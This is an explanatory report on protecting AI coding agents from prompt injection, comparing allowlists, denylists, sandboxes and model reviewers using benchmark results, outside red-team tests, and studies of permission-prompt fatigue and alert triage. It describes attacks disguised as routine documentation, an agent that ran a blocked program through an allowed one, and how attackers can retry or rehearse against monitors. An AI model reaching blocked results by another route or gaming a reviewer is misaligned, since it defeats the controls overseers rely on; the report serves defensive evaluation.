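Zhu and colleagues ran 2,500 trials of six coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 as the agent. Each of the 23 tasks asked for legitimate work, but the agent's environment also contained material that presented a harmful action as a routine part of the job. For example, documentation might describe deleting a database table as a necessary check.

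Ordinary code then checked the files, databases and network records to see whether the work was complete and the harm had occurred. In the table, attack success is the share of checks for harm that found it, and task utility is the share of checks on the requested work that passed. Each row compares trials with and without one protection, using only the tools that allow both settings.

| Protection | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Task utility without it | Task utility with it |
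|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Network restrictions | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Pattern filter for injections | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Model reviewer | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |

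The protections can't be ranked from these results, because each was tested on its own tasks, usually only two, and the attacks had different success rates before any protection was added. The denylist lowered attack success by 40.4 percentage points and the allowlist by 48.1, but the attacks used to test the denylist succeeded only 41.7% of the time without it. The attacks were also fixed in advance, which favors a denylist because nobody was looking for commands it had left out.

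The allowlist and the denylist did little harm to useful work, and task utility even rose with the denylist. One attack led agents to copy a secret signing key into a report the user had asked for, which spoiled the report. When the denylist stopped the copying, the report came out as the user wanted.

Network restrictions stopped nearly all the attacks but also a lot of legitimate work, because both needed the network. Of the 162 utility checks lost, 161 required a connection. The pattern filter, which could be switched on and off in only one tool, searches tool output for typical injection wording and adds a warning. It made almost no difference. With the filter on, 14 of 60 checks for harm were positive, compared with 16 with it off. Such a filter has nothing to match when an injected instruction reads like ordinary project documentation.

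The averages hide large differences between tools, which depended on whether each tool's restriction covered the route the attack took. With an allowlist, attack success was 18.3% in Qwen Code and 23.3% in Claude Code, but 80.0% in Codex and 95.0% in a tool called gptme. Limits on file locations cut attack success to zero in Codex and gptme, but it stayed at 90% or above in the other two tools, so the average of 46.9% doesn't describe any of the four.

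Many of the attacks that still succeeded against allowlists did so by reaching the same effect through another route. In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run a forbidden program, and the agent later ran it through an allowed one. The agent had read that the program was a required check and was trying to finish the job. Nobody had told it to evade the restriction. In another trial with the same settings, the agent completed the task without running the program at all.

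### A model in place of automatic approval

The last row of the table compares two ways of handling permission requests that a tool would normally put to the user. In one setting the tool approved them all automatically, and in the other a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, decided each one. Having the model decide cut attack success from 95.6% to 29.2%, but it also lowered task utility by 18.3 points.

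| Tool | Attack success, automatic approval | Attack success, model reviewer | Task utility, automatic approval | Task utility, model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 96.7% | 81.7% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude Code | 100% | 43.3% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 100% | 3.3% | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| gptme | 100% | 45.0% | 97.7% | 66.9% |
| Qwen Code | 90.0% | 0% | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 86.7% | 1.7% | 93.1% | 60.8% |

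The agent's model, the reviewer and its criteria were the same in every tool, so most of this spread probably comes from the tools themselves, which send different actions to the reviewer. The reviewer prevented nearly all the harm in Gemini CLI and lowered utility by 2.3 points, but most of the harm still occurred in Codex. A learned monitor's miss rate therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

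Zhu and colleagues' figures show that even a fairly small general-purpose model, used as a reviewer, can stop many attacks disguised as routine work. The pattern filter mostly failed to stop such attacks on its own set of tasks. Because they used that kind of model, the figures don't show how well the reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI supply would do.

### Two outside tests of Claude Code

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published the results of two tests by outside companies. In one, Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against those attacks. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets combined, the share of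 attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Part of that improvement could come from tuning to the attacks Apollo had shared, so the other set is more informative. On that set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the previous one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the previous one had caught. If the previous classifier missed 12% of this set too, the new one missed about 8%. The gain seems to carry over to similar new attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

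Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for a service Apollo plans to offer to developers of monitors, starting with the leading AI companies. Apollo also sells its own monitoring product. Neither company's account mentions who paid for the work. Apollo was free to report weaknesses, but it isn't a disinterested judge of AI companies' products because it is seeking more work from them.

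Most of the improvement came from the extra facts about repositories and unsaved work. Ptacek and Newsham had similarly concluded that some ambiguities need a second source of information. But Apollo points out that more context also increases the risk of prompt injection, which is why Anthropic keeps tool results out of the classifier's input. Apollo also leaves open the question of when a monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

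Apollo also used existing benchmarks, including MonitoringBench. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer had a recall of 96.1% on the hard version. This measure is generous, because a session counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even one that isn't the attack.

Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer.

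The zero is weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks, however, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of them without it. With the permission checks off, the average attack success rate was 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The OpenAI result is better evidence that a monitor can help. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer, and the rate was more than two-thirds lower with the reviewer. The sandbox, which full access turns off, may account for some of the drop.

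Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the results, so attacks tuned to Opus 5 and its classifier might succeed more often. The test also left out the protections built into each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, which could change the comparison.

If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the 720 attempts are closer to 72 independent ones, and no successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed later the same month to have found an attack that beat auto mode 80% of the time.

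### A gap that always works and a chance that sometimes does

A gap in a rule lets the same attack through every time, for every user of that rule, until someone fixes it. A learned classifier may block an attack on one attempt and allow it on the next, so attackers can gain by trying again. If a monitor misses 7% of attacks and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is 1 − 0.93ⁿ, or about 52% for ten tries. Ending the session after three denials limits attackers to three tries and lowers the chance to about 20%.

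Claude Code also has a looser limit of twenty blocks in a session, and at least one of twenty independent tries would succeed about 77% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI stops a session after repeated denials partly so that the agent is less likely to try to game the reviewer.

But independence is a strong assumption. Let *q* be the chance that a particular attack gets past the monitor on one try. The miss rate is the average of *q* over all the attacks in a test, and the chance of success within *n* tries of the same attack is the average of 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Very different monitors can have the same 7% miss rate:

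| How the misses are distributed | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack has a 7% chance | 7% | 20% | 52% |
| 14% of attacks have a 50% chance, the rest none | 7% | 12% | 14% |
| 7% of attacks always work, the rest never | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The last row describes a rule, where repeating an unchanged attack doesn't help the attacker. The first row is the worst case for a given miss rate, as long as the attacker doesn't change the attack between tries. A learned monitor should fall between the two, but its exact position can't be determined from a single miss rate.

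The nearest published evidence is on how well agents themselves resist prompt injections. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, as reported by The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Assuming independence is nearly right for ten attempts but far too pessimistic for a hundred, presumably because some of the attacks hardly ever work. Newer models do much better. The Decoder gives a success rate after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

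Attackers who change their approach after each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Handley et al. and Wagner and Soto both assume that attackers can get a copy of the detector to study. This is realistic for coding agents, since anyone can subscribe to Claude Code and OpenAI publishes the source code of its reviewer. Attackers can rehearse on their own computers, where session limits don't protect anyone else, and then use only the version that works best. An older Anthropic test gives some idea of how much persistence helps. An automated attacker had 100 attempts at each browser environment. Against Opus 4.5, the original safeguards reduced its success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

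Attackers can also rehearse against rules, and doing so tells them for certain whether an attack will get through. But rehearsal helps less when a rule depends on facts they can't change, such as which card paid for an order, or on where a piece of data came from. Knowing exactly how such a rule works doesn't give them a way past it.

The two kinds of monitor also perform differently when someone plants one attack where many agents will read it. Suppose 100 agents read it and try to carry it out. If they share a hand-written rule, either all 100 attempts succeed or none do, depending on whether the rule covers the attack. A learned monitor that misses this attack 7% of the time would let about seven through. An operator might notice the other 93 or so refusals and warn the others, whereas a gap in the rule would produce no refusals.

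Once someone finds a gap, a rule is easier to repair than a classifier. Adding a prohibition to a denylist can't make it miss anything it already blocked, but after Anthropic changed its classifier, it missed about 2% of the attacks it used to catch. A single replay confirms that a new rule blocks the attack. If a classifier let the attack through 7% of the time, it takes about 300 replays without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1%.

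## What each design asks of the people who run it

Users answer a monitor's permission prompts, security staff investigate its alarms, and somebody has to write and update its rules. If the monitor uses a model, somebody also has to test, retest and pay for that model. Reducing one kind of work often adds another. For example, a team that wants fewer prompts usually has to write more rules or run a model on more actions.

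### Answering prompts

Anthropic treats the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that users click reflexively. But most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some requests. People have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, though, because they may prefer another approach.

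Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure attention more directly. The testers did coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

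Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116 others, and testers refused only 6 (5%) of those. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of auto mode's 937, a very small gain for having people answer every prompt.

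Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm, and they had a reason to keep clicking until the task was done. The published results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused. These problems probably can't account for a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% may be a poor estimate of how often developers would protect their own databases.

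People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry went through a simulated day in which an assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on those a model passed to them. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

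| | Decide every action | Model chooses what to ask | Write own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that decided on every action blocked unrequested actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. That group's prompts described consequences instead of shell commands, and there were only 18. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had no long run of harmless prompts to get used to.

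The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants in its group, who approved them 46% of the time. A monitor that refers an action to a person prevents it only if that person rejects it.

The rule writers blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. "Ask" was a reasonable choice, since a rule against spending money would also have stopped the airport ride that the user wanted, but it postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. The rule writers saw fewer prompts than the group that decided on everything, but the total time they saved was not statistically significant. Yan recruited extra rule writers after the random assignment, and the difference between the rule writers and the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

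Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that these requests defeat the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

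Reading approval prompts carefully also doesn't help much if they lack the important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

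### What OpenAI's snapshot leaves out

In OpenAI's count of 10,000 agent actions, manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. The learned monitor approved 713 of those requests and interrupted users only 3 times. Participants in Yan's study took about 8 seconds per prompt, so answering 720 prompts would take about an hour and a half. Under manual approval, an agent left to work overnight would stop at the first prompt.

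The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were wrong. Trębacz and colleagues judged the reviewer's usability by how often it approved requests that users had approved, which was 99.1% of the time. This is a fair measure of how rarely the reviewer gets in the way, but it is weak evidence of safety if users approve almost everything.

People who want to know how well a monitor that removes prompts works still have to read a random sample of its approvals to look for wrong ones. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were wrong. Even 1% of 713 would be about seven wrong approvals, as many as the reviewer's denials.

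### Investigating alarms

Security staff who receive a monitor's alerts have to work out which ones matter. Teams in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's systems for attacks, have done this for years. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven centres.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. The analyst added that "we still have to look at them". One survey participant estimated that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

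Most of the alarms behind the 99% were what analysts called "benign triggers", accurate alarms about legitimate activity. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened. For instance, an alarm about an outdated version of Java may be correct even though the company has a business reason to keep that version. Similarly, an agent monitor that flags every force-push is working as written when it flags one the user requested.

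Some noisy rules stay on because removing them would leave a gap. One analyst had a customer that sold a "drop table", which the analyst took to be a fold-down table. Each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection because "drop table" is also a database command. The analyst considered the rule poor but said the centre could not turn it off. Firms that monitor other companies' networks have another reason to tolerate noise. Their analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they raise doubtful alarms to avoid fines or looking incompetent.

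Analysts most respected alarms from rules they had written for their own site, and had little respect for alarms that came without a reason. This supports readable rules, but not all hand-written ones, because some of the distrusted alarms came from commercial signatures whose logic the vendor kept secret. The sample was small and recruited through contacts. Five of the seven centres were in Britain and five were in the security industry, so other centres may differ.

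The number of alerts can be very large. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day.

Even experienced staff often can't explain their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts half an hour to judge six real cases from their own centre. The analysts classified 60 of 72 correctly but correctly explained only 22 of those. In one case, 11 of the 12 recognised a developer's traffic as harmless, but only one explained why. The 83% accuracy is less impressive because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%.

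Rules are harder to maintain when analysts don't know what caused an alarm. An analyst who senses that an alarm is harmless can close it, but needs to know the cause to write a narrow exception. The analysts often blamed missing information, although nearly all the information they wanted was in the logs or the company's list of equipment.

Better tools can reduce the work of finding evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), by Banstola, Irving and colleagues, describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university's security centre, where two researchers worked as analysts. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into another and only a small part of it judging the evidence. The team built an AI assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts a report but cannot change anything. It saved its heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of the time per ticket. The estimate is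 rough because it relies on analysts' recollections of how long manual work took. Analysts adopted the assistant more readily once they could easily verify its reports.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for alerts about its own coding agents. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads the user's original request, the approvals and the tool results, then gives its analysis to the security team. The analysis can show whether harmless activity triggered an alert, which is often unclear from a log of commands alone.

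### Why strict rules become loose

Users who tire of prompts write rules to stop them, and these rules are often broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so either nearly all the rule writers had broad rules or about half did.

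Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided the prompts in other ways, by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. It also found that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Suppose a user approves "python test_login.py" and writes a rule to allow it. The agent next runs "python test_payments.py", which the rule doesn't cover, so the user gets another prompt. After a dozen of these, the user, who only wants to stop approving tests, allows every command that begins with "python". This rule permits almost anything, because the agent can now run any Python script without a prompt, including one it has just written.

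Trębacz and colleagues noticed the same habit at OpenAI. One configuration file even contained a permanent approval for a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections off. Similarly, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists blanket suppression rules among the ways overloaded security analysts cope.

Defenders of rules can reply that users shouldn't write them. At OpenAI, administrators set requirements that keep Codex inside its sandbox, and employees cannot override them. The network policy blocks some sites and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones. This keeps strict rules from drifting into loose ones, at least for settings that users can't change.

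Administrators can still write rules that are too broad. One of OpenAI's published examples allows any command beginning with "kubectl get", so that agents can inspect a Kubernetes system while debugging. The command for reading a stored password begins the same way, so the rule would allow that too unless another control blocked it. A rule can also be too narrow. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for "git push" won't match the same operation written as "git -C <folder> push".

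Central rules work best for prohibitions that apply to everyone. Permissions are harder because they depend on each team's work, which keeps changing. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health told Vorwerck that maintaining lists of approved commands by hand was tedious. OpenAI still uses its model reviewer for requests that leave the sandbox, and it studies its logs to find where the restrictions need tuning.

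Policy compilers can draft much of a policy, but people or software still have to check it. Yan built a system in which a model sorted tools into categories so that a plain rule such as "never delete" could apply to all of them. In a simulation, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and blocked 4% of the others. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them inconsistent action labels. The system saves each label, which makes later decisions consistent but also preserves mistakes.

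### Running and retesting a model

A learned monitor replaces some of this work with delay and computing costs. Anthropic says each check sends part of the transcript to the classifier and adds a round trip, but it doesn't say how long that takes. OpenAI monitors the added delay but doesn't publish a figure. Microsoft reports 85 milliseconds for its small decision model, which would add 17 seconds over 200 checks. A larger model that took two seconds per check would add nearly seven minutes, although no one would need to be present.

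The cost per check depends mainly on the model and the length of the transcript. If each check used 10,000 tokens of input, 1,000 checks would cost about $0.42 at Microsoft's price. At $3 per million tokens, they would cost $30, before any discount for repeated text. Anthropic's two-stage classifier design keeps costs down. The company no longer charges individual subscribers and small teams for these checks, but separate classifier calls still count towards usage on Enterprise and API accounts.

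Someone must also describe the organisation to the classifier. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats only the working folder and the project's own repositories as trusted, so it may block an upload to a team's storage until somebody adds it to the trusted list. Anthropic suggests adding the most important services first and the rest as blocks occur. It also offers a command that drafts the description from the project's files and past commands.

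The people who run a learned classifier still have to write rules, though they can write them in ordinary English. Mistakes in these rules can be serious. If an administrator writes a custom list of actions to block and leaves out the marker that means "keep the defaults", the new list replaces the built-in one, and the classifier loses its standard rules against force-pushes and production deployments.

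Changing the model may change decisions even when the policy stays the same, so each model needs its own test. Anthropic has already changed its default classifier, and customers can now choose another model. A tester would need about 400 harmful actions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 17% to 25%. Anthropic's March test had 52. Running the same actions through both models would reduce the number needed, but most customers presumably have no collection of harmful actions to test with.

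Denials can also be hard to understand, because Claude Code usually gives only the name of a rule. The user can look up the rule's wording, but that doesn't explain why the classifier matched the action to it. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action and displays a different message.

Developers who keep running into the same block can also weaken a learned monitor. They can add an exception in plain English, which may override the organisation's ordinary block rules for the classifier, but they can't override fixed deny rules set by administrators.

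Some engineers who use auto mode still review their most sensitive work by hand. One at Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every tool call when an agent works on production infrastructure, and one at Nuro reviews comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. Prompting people only for a few important actions should help them pay attention. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts may not be enough unless each one also explains what the action would do.
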